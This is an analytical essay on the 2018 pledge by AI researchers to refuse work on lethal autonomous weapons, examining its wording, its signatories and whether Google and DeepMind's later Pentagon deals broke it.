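# Pledges by AI researchers at different employers to refuse harmful work, and whether they were kept

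## What a refusal pledge is and how it is meant to work

A refusal pledge is a public promise not to do a stated kind of work, whoever the employer is. Physicists and software workers have made such promises. The best-known one in artificial intelligence is the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, announced it in Stockholm on 18 July 2018. Its signers promised to "neither participate in nor support" the making, trade or use of weapons that pick out and kill people on their own. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, signed as an organisation, and its three founders signed as individuals.

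On 27 April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its AI models in classified work for "any lawful government purpose". According to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), the parties agree that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but also that Google has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Without a veto, Google has set no binding limit on this use.

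Several of the people who signed the pledge in 2018 were still running Google's AI work on the day of the sale to the Pentagon. It is hard to settle whether they broke their word. DeepMind had signed the pledge, but the contract was with its parent company. The product was also a general-purpose model, so nobody at Google had to design a lethal autonomous weapon. Developers build such models for many uses, often without knowing what a given customer does with them.

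### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person switches it on, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radar reflections, and it strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The ICRC points out that the person who launched the weapon does not choose or even know the specific target, or exactly when and where it will strike.

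A weapon doesn't need AI to fit this definition. Landmines fit it, as do some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to hit) and the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Apart from mines, armed forces have mostly used such weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, nearly always with a human supervisor who can step in. Lethal autonomous weapons are the narrower class that selects and attacks human targets without human intervention. The organisers' announcement, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018), excluded both the human-controlled drones of the day and systems that only defend against other weapons. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have already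 appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet in wide use.

The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes software that helps a human decide. So a language model that ranks possible targets for an officer, who then orders the strike, is not part of an autonomous weapon, however much the officer relies on it. This exclusion matters a good deal for AI companies, because much of what an army might want from a general-purpose model is help of this kind.

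### Asking for a ban and promising to refuse

Three years before the pledge, many of the same people had signed a different document, an open letter on autonomous weapons. The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented it at a conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other signers at the launch. By the following January, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others.

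The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) warned of an arms race. It argued that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, the others would almost certainly follow. Unlike nuclear bombs, the weapons need no rare or costly materials, so the letter predicted that every significant power could mass-produce them and that sooner or later they would reach the black market, terrorists and dictators. The letter covered weapons such as armed quadcopters that hunt for people who meet set criteria, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones. It called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which only governments can enact.

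An open letter of this sort asks someone else to act and need not commit its signers to anything. The 2015 letter comes closest to a commitment when it says that most AI researchers "have no interest in building AI weapons", which describes what most of the profession prefers. Max Tegmark, a founder of the institute, told a journalist that the experts were saying they wanted nothing to do with such weapons, but a signer could have joined a maker of autonomous weapons the next week without violating the letter.

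The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) is an open letter that contains a refusal pledge. The signers repeated their appeal to governments, then gave their reason for also making a promise of their own: with laws against the weapons "currently being absent", "we opt to hold ourselves to a high standard". Earlier letters from this circle had called on the United Nations to consider new rules, but this was the first time its members had pledged individually not to develop the technology, according to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), a news item on the site of a US defence information centre. The promise seems meant as a stopgap until governments pass laws, and those laws are still absent. In November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules,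 ABC News reported.

A company policy can resemble a refusal pledge, but it is the employer's own rule, and the employer can change it. Google's AI principles of 2018 ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. Google could remove that prohibition without any employee's agreement, and it did so in February 2025, as the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

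Workers who sign an open letter asking their employer or government to act have not made a refusal pledge, because they have not committed to refuse any work themselves. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reports that hundreds of Google's AI researchers signed a letter in April 2026 urging the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse such work. The letter did not oblige them to refuse anything if he went ahead. The same distinction applies when the signers come from several companies. In February, two coalitions that included staff of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI pressed their employers to reject the Pentagon's terms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of rival laboratories asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development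 should that become necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

A refusal pledge differs from a targeted boycott, in which people refuse to work with one named institution until it meets a stated condition. In 2018, dozens of AI and robotics experts boycotted KAIST, a South Korean research university, over its reported work with a defence firm. The university promised to stay away from autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control" (Meyer 2018, *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone*). KAIST could satisfy the boycotters by changing its own conduct, but no single institution's concession releases people who sign a refusal pledge, because they renounce a kind of work wherever it is done.

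### A promise that changes jobs with the signer

A personal pledge still binds researchers after they change employers, at least on paper, while a former employer's rules do not. This matters because senior staff move among the handful of firms that build the most capable AI models. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, announced a move from Google DeepMind to OpenAI. Two days later the Nobel laureate John Jumper said he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes firms placing extraordinary value on a very small number of such people. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a signer of the 2018 pledge, left in August 2026 to start a company in which Google will invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).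 His pledge still applies to him, whatever policy the new company adopts on military work.

Another worry is that a researcher who refuses a task alone may only pass it to a colleague or a competitor. *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, starts from the guess that researchers continue with work that troubles them partly because they feel powerless by themselves. It proposes a pledge under which each researcher would stop working on improving AI models for some months, but only if enough peers across the leading laboratories had promised the same. The 2018 pledge has no such condition. It bound each signer however many others signed, which leaves a signer exposed if nobody else acts.

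### From a signature to a weapon that nobody builds

For a refusal pledge to change what companies build by way of refusal itself, six things have to go right:

1. The text covers a task that somebody really faces.
2. Enough of the people who matter to that task sign.
3. A signer who meets the task recognises it as the one in the text.
4. The signer refuses.
5. The employer cannot easily replace the signer.
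6. The employer, or its customer, gives way.

Any one of these steps can fail while the rest hold. If each had an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole sequence would succeed only about one time in four.

Google's sale shows how a pledge's wording can leave unclear which work it covers. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) argues that a signer who stays to build the best AI available is supporting the development of autonomous weapons if the employer supplies that AI without restriction to a military that wants them. Turner also states the obvious defence, that failing to prohibit a use is different from supporting it. Google describes the arrangement as access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms. The Pentagon contracts of 2025 suggest that this description doesn't fully cover the wider relationship. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand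 With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) obtained papers in which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each agreed, for up to $200 million, to build prototypes for uses ranging from "warfighting" to logistics. The pledge's wording applies more directly to an engineer on a warfighting prototype than to a colleague who trains the underlying model, and it may not apply at all to an engineer on a logistics prototype.

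The number of signatures on a pledge doesn't show how much it would hinder the work. The institute's page lists 5,218 for the 2018 pledge, but a professor whom no arms maker would hire takes nothing away from a weapons programme by declining to join it. Turner thought that losing a hundred ordinary research engineers would matter little to Google, but that losing ten people who were hard to replace might be enough, and that losing Dean alone might be too.

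Work that a signer has pledged to refuse is especially hard to recognise when it involves general-purpose models. Unlike the designer of a mine's trigger, who knows what it is for, someone who improves a model's reasoning does not learn which military operation later used it. On a classified network, the company may not learn either. Turner notes that even the head of Anthropic did not know what part, if any, its model Claude had played in the bombing of an Iranian girls' school. Turner writes that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility," which seems right ethically. But in practice, signers who will never see the forbidden use have no clear occasion to object except when their employer signs the contract, before any such use has taken place.

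The signer then has to follow through. Those who walk out against their managers' wishes risk their jobs, and according to the LessWrong proposal, a foreign researcher in the United States on an H-1B work visa would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. There are also respectable reasons to stay, chiefly the hope of steering the company from within. The 2018 text sets no penalty for signers who fail to follow through for either reason. Turner holds that a pledge "binds, even when it is personally costly", but the signer alone has to enforce it.

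When a signer refuses a task, someone else may do it, either inside the firm or at a rival. These two kinds of substitution call for different remedies. Dean may have been close to irreplaceable at Google, but the Pentagon already had agreements with OpenAI and xAI for classified use, and Turner concedes that xAI would have supplied its models whatever Google did. Turner argues that if Google had shown independence early, OpenAI and Anthropic might have joined it in a common front. That may be right, but the managements of all three companies would have had to agree, and a researcher's pledge does not commit management.

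Past refusals can make customers hesitate before anyone refuses again. In March 2026 The New York Times reported, in a passage that Turner reproduces, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after employees protested, and might back out again. Google still signed with the Pentagon the next month.

The organisers of the 2018 pledge also wanted to stigmatise the weapons, and Conn wrote that the signers hoped their example would encourage lawmakers to reach an international agreement. The pledge could have these effects even if employers can replace engineers who refuse, but it matters whether outsiders believe the promise. Turner thinks that signers who stay in their jobs and say nothing after a deal like Google's make their next commitment less credible.

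## What the 2018 pledge says and who signed it

The 2018 pledge is about 300 words long and is mostly argument. The signers hold that nobody should delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine, partly because it might then be impossible to hold anyone culpable for the death. They add that weapons which kill without human intervention would destabilise every country, and they call on governments to pass laws against them. In a single clause near the end, the signers themselves promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons.

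The pledge's wording has not changed since the launch, when Gizmodo's *Thousands of Top AI Experts Vow to Never Build Lethal Autonomous Weapons* printed it in full. People who signed years later therefore made the same promise as DeepMind's founders. The Future of Life Institute has only added a note that 30 countries endorse a ban, up from 26 in July 2018.

### The clause and its gaps

The four activities in the clause involve many people besides engineers. An exporter who sells such a weapon breaks the promise, and so does an officer who launches one. "Participate in" clearly covers whoever writes the targeting code. "Support" is harder to interpret, and the pledge does not define it. It could mean paying for a weapon, supplying a part for it, or working for a company that sells something useful to the people who build one.

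The pledge describes lethal autonomous weapons only in passing, as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". It sets no minimum for what counts as intervention, so signers must judge whether an operator who glances at a screen and presses a button has intervened.

The pledge also has no end date. The signers gave the absence of laws as their reason for promising, which may imply that the promise lapses once strong laws exist. It is unclear whether a treaty that allowed some of these weapons under restrictions would end it. The signers may not all have had the same duration in mind. *About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018), published alongside the text, quotes one signer who asks armies for restraint until they understand how the technology fails, which sounds like a moratorium, and another who wants a treaty that prohibits the weapons outright.

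The pledge does not require signers to resign, object or tell anyone if their employer starts to build such a weapon in another department. It doesn't specify who would receive a colleague's report of a breach or decide whether one had occurred. It also doesn't explain how to withdraw. A signer who changed their mind could presumably ask the Future of Life Institute, which offers a contact for questions. But the public list has no dates or record of removals, so an outsider can't tell from it whether a missing name was ever there.

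Organisations signed the same clause as individuals, and it is unclear whom an organisation's signature commits. University College London signed, for example, and presumably nobody there thinks this stops a lecturer who never saw the pledge from advising an arms company in their own time. But if the pledge doesn't bind the university's staff, it isn't obvious what it means for the university not to participate.

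### Two readings of "support"

On a narrow reading, signers break the promise only if they work on, trade or use a particular lethal autonomous weapon, or knowingly give direct help to someone who does. The word "support" still adds something to the promise on this reading. Vy Capital, an investment firm, signed the pledge, and the obvious way for an investor to support a weapon is to fund its maker.

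On a broad reading, signers also break the promise by knowingly making these weapons easier to build or use, however indirectly.

The 2018 publicity favours the narrow reading. The press release that Conn published was headlined with the signers "Promising Not to Develop Lethal Autonomous Weapons", and the headline did not mention support. Gizmodo reported that the experts had vowed never to apply their skills to creating such machines. The signature of Rick Smith, the chief executive of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, also hints at the narrow reading, since he evidently didn't think he was renouncing weapons in general.

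The pledge's wording favours the broad reading. The signers said they were holding themselves to "a high standard", and they promised more than not taking part. A reading that let them supply everything except the final assembly would be hard to reconcile with that standard.

*The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) takes a broad view of what counts as contributing to harm. It borrows the idea of an "implicated subject", a person who helps to sustain a harm, or benefits from it, without directing it. It places AI researchers in this position even when their research is basic, because military funders influence what the field works on. It cites an analysis of Pentagon grant calls from 2007 to 2023, which found that programmes for basic research could favour applicants who would build long-term relations with the department or train students for defence jobs. By the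 figures it quotes, the potential value of the Pentagon's AI-related spending rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion between 2022 and 2023. If this kind of contribution counted as support, many of the professors who signed the pledge would have to reconsider their grants.

But implication is a poor test of whether somebody has broken a promise, and Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, who say it implies neither blame nor guilt, don't offer it as one. Almost everyone in the field is implicated in their sense, including people who have campaigned against these weapons for years, and one could extend the idea to taxpayers. A broad reading of the pledge needs a limit to be usable, and knowledge seems the natural one. Signers would be responsible for help that they knew they were giving or could easily have found out about.

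Anyone who wanted the pledge to cover indirect help could have put that in writing, as Lucid, an AI company that signed, did in its own comment. Lucid promised that it "will not allow use of any AI technology it creates for weaponry". This is much stricter than the pledge because it rules out weapons of every kind and makes the company answerable for what its customers do.

### Four jobs under the two readings

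| Job | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Writing targeting software for a drone that attacks people by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Building image analysis that a person reviews before any strike | Allowed | Depends on how real the review is |
| Writing software that fires interceptors at incoming missiles | Allowed | Allowed |
| Training a general-purpose model that the employer later sells on "any lawful use" terms | Allowed | Doubtful once the signer knows the terms |

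An engineer who writes the drone's targeting software takes part in developing the weapon, so the pledge rules out that work under either reading. Some cases are less clear. A manufacturer might build the drone to wait for an operator's approval and include a setting that turns the approval off. The engineer could then call it a supervised weapon, but that excuse is weak if everybody knows the customer wants the setting. Aiming the drone at tanks instead of people doesn't help much either, since tanks have crews.

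Image analysis is harder to classify under the pledge. Suppose an engineer trains a system to mark vehicles and people in drone footage, an analyst checks the marks, and an officer decides whether to strike. Google did this general type of work on Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone imagery. According to Conn, the pledge covers a weapon when "no person makes the final decision to authorize lethal force". Here the officer makes that decision, so the narrow reading allows the engineer's work.

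On the broad reading, it matters what the analyst and the officer actually do. If they have a few seconds for each target and approve nearly all of them, their decision is close to a formality. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and Its Applications*, a 2025 conference paper, lists the erosion of human oversight among the risks of autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. With modest changes, someone else might also use the engineer's software to guide a drone without an analyst. The engineer would have trouble denying support for autonomous weapons if they had good reason to expect either outcome, but would have kept the pledge if they had no such reason.

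The pledge does not forbid automatic missile defence. Interceptors fit its phrase about selecting and engaging targets without human intervention, but the pledge covers only "lethal" weapons and is concerned with decisions to take a human life. The organisers' press release confirms this by exempting purely defensive systems. However, the release is not part of the text that people signed, and it came out on launch day, when about 2,400 individuals had already signed. The exemption also depends on the target, so a missile-defence battery that can fire by itself at crewed aircraft becomes a lethal autonomous weapon whenever somebody uses it that way.

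The narrow and broad readings differ most over work on general-purpose models. Researchers may train such a model when nobody plans to use it in a weapon and there is no military customer. Under the narrow reading, they take no part in a weapon at that stage, and a later sale can't turn their finished work into a breach. The finished work isn't a breach under the broad reading either, if that reading covers only what researchers do knowingly, because they could not have known about the sale. The difficulty begins when the employer signs the military contract and the researchers keep improving the model.

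The pledge was a stopgap for laws that still don't exist, so a contract that permits "any lawful use" leaves open the gap the pledge was meant to fill. A signer who knows the contract's terms therefore knows that they may allow the use the pledge forbids.

But the signer usually never learns whether the forbidden use happened. One could argue that a person supports a weapon only if the weapon eventually exists, or, as Turner does, that handing over the means without conditions is enough. The clause is compatible with both views, so its wording alone can't settle the question.

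The pledge is clear about the drone and, when read with the press release, about missile defence. It allows work on image analysis as long as a person actually makes the decision. It is unclear about work on the general-purpose model, which is unfortunate because, of these jobs, that one most resembles what leading AI companies now employ researchers to do.

### How many signed

At the launch, Conn reported that 2,400 individuals from 90 countries and more than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries had signed. The World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) put the number of organisations at 150, while WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons* put it at more than 170. The counts most likely differ because the list was growing and the writers looked at different times.

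The Future of Life Institute's counter showed 5,218 signatures in 2026. The institute's page for the pledge is dated 6 June 2018, six weeks before the announcement, so it had probably been collecting signatures before then. If so, it gathered nearly as many in those six weeks as in the eight years that followed.

The total is somewhat too high because some signatories are listed more than once. Several well-known academics appear twice, including Andrew Barto, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, and one artist appears three times. The list of organisations has about 260 entries, but two companies appear twice and two entries read only "founder" and "Journal". Some individuals gave only a first name, and one professor in Vienna seems to have entered a street in the name field.

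These flaws make little difference to the total. In a sample of 200 entries, at least seven repeated a name that appears elsewhere on the list with matching or compatible details. Each person should be counted once, so about half of these entries are surplus, or just under 2% of the sample. Removing the same share from the full list would leave more than 5,000 entries.

A bigger weakness is that signers' identities are hard to verify. The form requires a full name, and the only method of verification the Future of Life Institute describes is a link to a public declaration by the signer. This hardly matters for Demis Hassabis or Elon Musk, whom the organisers named in their announcement. But readers can't tell from the page whether an unknown software engineer with no employer listed is a real person.

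The form also invites people to add their names "to express your support", so signatories may well think they are endorsing a campaign rather than promising to turn down a job. The distinction matters for a researcher at DeepMind, but not for the many other signatories who were never going to be offered such a job.

### Who they were

The 200 entries come from ten places in the list of individuals, with 20 consecutive names from each. One is the top of the list, and the other nine lie at roughly even distances down the text of the page. Sorting them by the job that each person gave produces the following groups:

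| Group | Entries out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Staff and students of universities and research institutes, in any subject | 73 |
| Google and DeepMind | 9 |
| Technical jobs elsewhere, including founders and investors in technology | 56 |
| Other occupations, or none stated | 62 |

The figures are approximate because some people would fit two groups. They also understate the share of people outside the field, who are mostly near the bottom of the list, where entries are shorter and equal stretches of text contain more names. At the first three places below the top, 45 of the 60 people were from universities or research institutes. At the last three places, three were, and 46 had other occupations or stated none. The 46 included a baker, a circus artist, a waitress and a primary school teacher.

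The sample overstates Google's share because the company's staff cluster near the top of the list, where five of the first 20 names are Google or DeepMind employees. In the whole list, about 70 entries, or between 1% and 2% of the signatures, give one of the two as an employer. These signatories include the three founders of DeepMind, Jeff Dean, research scientists, security engineers, product managers and an intern.

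Several of the most prominent signers had close ties to the organiser. Fortune (2018) noted that Musk sat on the institute's board, and Max Tegmark and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn listed the institute among their affiliations. Two signing organisations, the European Association for AI and the Swedish AI Society, also helped to organise the Stockholm conference where Tegmark announced the pledge. This may partly explain why European universities are so prominent. Colleagues also seem to have recruited one another, since four people from the Free University of Bozen-Bolzano, in northern Italy, appear one after another on the list.

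### Who was missing

Few signatories list another large technology company as their employer. About three name Microsoft, about three name Amazon, and one names Facebook. Musk mentions having co-founded OpenAI, but nobody seems to have signed as a member of its staff. DeepMind is the only one of today's leading AI developers that signed as an organisation. Google itself, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and OpenAI did not. Anthropic and xAI did not yet exist in 2018, and no later entry appears to name them.

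These counts are incomplete because many software engineers left out their employer's name, and some of them surely worked at these firms. One engineer signed twice and named Google only the second time. Still, it would take many such omissions to close a gap of seventy to three.

The defence industry is nearly absent too. The list includes a researcher at Thales, the French defence and electronics group, a scientist at Sweden's defence research agency and a handful of military personnel. No entry appears to name Lockheed Martin or Palantir. Staff at such companies would be the most likely to be asked to do the work the pledge forbids, and the companies can recruit from the same profession as the signers. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia give the example of Helsing, a German company that makes AI-enabled attack drones, whose chief scientist used to be one of the heads of Facebook's AI research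 laboratory.

The organisers gave the number of countries represented but no breakdown, and the list does not record nationality, so the only guide is the institutions that signatories named. Most are European, North American or Australian. Only about half a dozen entries give an affiliation in mainland China, including one at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one at the research institute of the technology company Tencent, and perhaps three give one in Israel. China's government was then among the 26 that backed some type of ban, yet few of the country's researchers signed, perhaps because an English form launched at a European conference did not reach many of them. Because its signatories are concentrated at Google and in Western universities, the pledge does not bind most of the world's weapons engineers.

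### Whether the signers were typical

People who sign a pledge are not a random sample of their profession, so we can't tell from their signatures how common their view was. The most useful survey on this point dates from autumn 2019. People who have entered the field since then may think differently, but the survey describes the profession the pledge addressed.

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues sent a survey to 3,030 researchers who had published at the two largest machine-learning conferences, and 524 replied. Each respondent considered two of three kinds of military work and rated whether researchers in their own country should do it, on a scale from −2 (strong opposition) to +2 (strong support). The average rating was −1.3 for lethal autonomous weapons, −0.3 for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and +0.5 for military logistics.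 The share strongly opposed was 58% for the weapons, 20% for surveillance and 6% for logistics.

Zhang and colleagues then asked the opponents what they would do if their own organisation took up the work. For lethal autonomous weapons, 75% of opponents said they would avoid working on the project and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. The 42% made up 31% of everyone asked, which implies that about 74% of the whole group opposed such work to some degree and about 55% would avoid working on it themselves. On the narrow reading, the pledge requires only that signers stay out of such work, so roughly half of these researchers said they would do what the signers had promised, whether or not they had signed a pledge.

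The true figure for the profession was probably lower. Only 17% of those invited replied, and they were more likely than the rest to work in universities, where refusing a weapons project carries less risk than it does in a company. The survey also combined resigning with threatening to resign, which are very different. It asked about a hypothetical project, which is easier to refuse than a real one.

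The differences between the three kinds of work are more reliable, because the same people answered about all three. The signers' opposition to lethal autonomous weapons was close to the mainstream view in their field, but refusing to do anything that might help an army would have been a minority position. If the signers shared their colleagues' views, most of them would not have understood the pledge as a promise to avoid work on military logistics, or on a general-purpose model that an army might use for logistics.

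A second survey from the same period also suggests this. *Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports what AI professionals in the United States thought of Pentagon-funded projects. About 40% of respondents were more willing to take part if a project had defensive uses, or if it came with stronger commitments to safety and privacy. Just over half worked, or had worked, for an employer with Pentagon contracts, and about a quarter had worked directly on a Pentagon-funded project. Those whose employers had such contracts tended to be more positive about the work, though it is unclear whether experience had reassured them or people with doubts had gone elsewhere.

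## What the signatories' employers did up to 2025

DeepMind's founders had tried to keep their work from being used by militaries before they signed the 2018 pledge. When Google bought the laboratory in 2014, Demis Hassabis insisted on a clause that prohibited military uses of its technology, according to a 2025 profile in Time. According to ITPro's *Demis Hassabis*, former Google executive Alan Eustace has indicated that Hassabis chose Google over a larger offer from Facebook on the understanding that Google would develop AI ethically. The clause isn't public, but when an interviewer later told Hassabis that he had signed such a contract, he did not dispute it.

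The 2014 condition was in one way much stricter than the 2018 pledge, because it covered all military applications and so would have ruled out logistics software as well as killer drones. It was also part of a contract, which ought to have made it easier to enforce than a public promise, but after the sale the people with the most reason to enforce it worked for Google, which it restrained. Time reports that the protection "quietly disappeared" after several corporate restructures. In one of these, announced in April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group (Google DeepMind, 2023). It is unclear whether the clause lapsed then or earlier.

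### Project Maven and Google's principles

In 2018 Google's staff won a larger concession than the pledge asks for when the company decided not to renew Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-imagery contract. Employees feared that the work could lead to automated targeting, and in April thousands signed a petition asking Sundar Pichai to cancel it. Olson, in *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on military artificial intelligence*, counts about 4,000 signatures and about a dozen resignations, while Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of dozens of resignations.

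On the narrow reading of the 2018 pledge, a Maven engineer could have signed it and carried on working. The Maven protesters objected to more than lethal autonomous weapons. They also had some practical advantages over people who sign a profession-wide pledge. They shared an employer, objected to a contract that would come up for renewal, and knew which executive could end it.

On 7 June 2018 Pichai published principles that listed four kinds of AI which Google would not design or deploy:

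- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to help directly in injuring them
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights
- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although here Google would go ahead if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks

The list did not ban all military work. Pichai said that Google might still help the armed forces with cybersecurity, training and veterans' healthcare. Kelleher complained that nobody could tell which weapons had injury as their principal purpose. This is even harder to judge for a general-purpose model, which has no principal purpose, and Google could have argued even in 2018 that the rules allowed it to sell one to an army. The main obstacle to that argument would have been the word "implementation",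 which seems to cover a targeting tool that somebody builds on such a model. Google had acknowledged that others, including the military, might use its AI in ways it did not intend, and Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist quoted in Santa Clara University's *Google CEO* (2018), asked what responsibility a developer has after release.

### What the pledge added at Google

The pledge came too late to have caused Google's retreat from Maven. Staff petitioned against the contract in April, and Google had decided to let it lapse before Pichai published his principles. The Future of Life Institute dates its page for the pledge only one day before the principles, and the announcement of the pledge came six weeks later. People at Google may have known a pledge was coming while they drafted the principles, but the staff protest is enough to explain the retreat.

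Google's existing policy may have influenced DeepMind's decision to sign, rather than the reverse. Google had already ruled out weapons designed to injure people by the time the pledge was announced, so DeepMind gave up little by signing. The 2014 clause suggests that the founders were sincere, but their signing is weak evidence of what they would do if keeping the pledge required giving up more.

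The pledge covered support for other people's weapons, which the principles did not, and Google couldn't repeal it. But people who wanted to restrain Google seem to have relied on the principles instead. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Turner, in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, attributes this to the principles, though Google also said that it lacked some of the required government certifications. In September 2022 Google workers and Palestinian activists cited the principles when they called on the company to leave Project Nimbus, a contract for cloud computing and machine-learning tools with the Israeli government, according to Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*.

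An employee has good reasons to prefer Google's own rule to the pledge. A manager has to take the rule seriously, and it covered surveillance as well as weapons with a human operator. It also applied to all of Google, whereas the pledge bound DeepMind but not the cloud division, which sold the contracts.

The public pledge not to support these weapons may still have made executives who signed it defend the principles more stubbornly in private, which could partly explain why Google's list lasted almost seven years. There is no direct evidence for or against this. The pledge became more useful to critics after Google dropped the weapons rule. Turner cited it in 2026 to argue that Jeff Dean should be ready to resign, but Google signed its Pentagon contract anyway.

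### Military customers before the rules changed

Google was selling to armed forces well before it removed the prohibition on weapons, and it had wanted this business since before the Maven protest. William Fitzgerald, who worked on Google's policy team and helped organise the protest, told Olson that Patrick Shanahan, then the US deputy defence secretary, visited Google's cloud headquarters in 2017. Staff there were already building what they would need for top-secret Pentagon projects. Fitzgerald now calls the victory over Maven "an anomaly in Silicon Valley's trajectory".

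Google told Computer Weekly in 2022 that Nimbus was for everyday government work such as finance, healthcare and education, not for highly sensitive or classified tasks. But by 2025, Time was reporting that Google sold AI systems developed under Hassabis to militaries including Israel's. These accounts show that the 2014 condition, which ruled out any military use, had failed by 2025. They don't establish a breach of the pledge on its narrow reading, because neither shows that anyone used Google's technology in a lethal autonomous weapon.

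### Why Google dropped the list

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the commitments on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the change that day in a Google post, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that since 2018 AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology on which countless organisations build products. They said companies could now look to common standards, because the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had published frameworks for using AI safely. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI, and argued that democracies should lead and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments on AI that "supports national security".

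This is a serious argument, because if authoritarian states will arm themselves with AI whatever Google does, a refusal by Google doesn't keep AI out of war and may leave democracies with worse tools to defend themselves. It is also fair to ask why a company's executives should decide what an elected government may do with a widely available technology. Hassabis described the danger more bluntly in a Time interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, saying that the world had become much more dangerous and that he no longer took it for granted that democratic values would win. He added that working with governments also helped Google work with regulated industries such as banking and healthcare. He denied having compromised in order to keep the chance to build advanced AI.

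In place of the list, Google promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to check whether the benefits of each piece of work "substantially outweigh potential risks". It would also consider whether a customer wanted custom technology or a widely available general-purpose product. Google didn't explain in the post how this would affect its decision, but presumably it meant to be more cautious about custom work. If so, selling a general-purpose model to an army, the case the pledge handles worst, would pass the new test most easily.

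Hassabis told Axios that Google's values and intent had not changed (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025). Turner objects that Hassabis cannot remove the prohibitions and also maintain that the principles have not changed. The 2018 text partly supports Hassabis, because it already included a test of benefits against risks, but that test applied only to technologies in the category of overall harm. Google ruled out weapons designed to injure people, whatever the benefits. In 2025 it made them subject to the same test as everything else.

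More fundamentally, Turner objects that a promise to weigh benefits and risks isn't a principle, because you adopt a principle beforehand so that you can't talk yourself out of it later. That goes a little too far, since a company can weigh them honestly and still say no. In February 2026 Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone-swarm technology after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes, although Google officially blamed a lack of resources. Google could weigh the harms in that case because it knew what the contest was for. It wouldn't know most of what an army did with a model on a classified network, so it couldn't weigh the harms of those uses.

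Another objection to the appeal to democracy is Turner's point that Google could supply the uses it thinks right and refuse the rest, even if the threat from authoritarian states is as grave as Hassabis believes. This would be hard to do, because a customer who dislikes the limits can buy from someone else. But it is still a good answer to the post, which gives reasons for working with governments and hardly any for working with them on weapons that injure people.

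The reference to common standards is weaker, because the US framework that Google names as the basis for its progress report is a voluntary method for managing risk and doesn't specify which weapons a company should refuse to work on. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, concluded from Google's sudden reversal of its own prohibitions that voluntary guidelines were no substitute for enforceable law, according to Computer Weekly. The organisation was unsure how far Google had followed the old principles, but noted that workers had at least been able to cite them. Amnesty International warned that Google could now sell products for mass surveillance and software that generates targets faster.

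### Clearpath, Element AI and other signers

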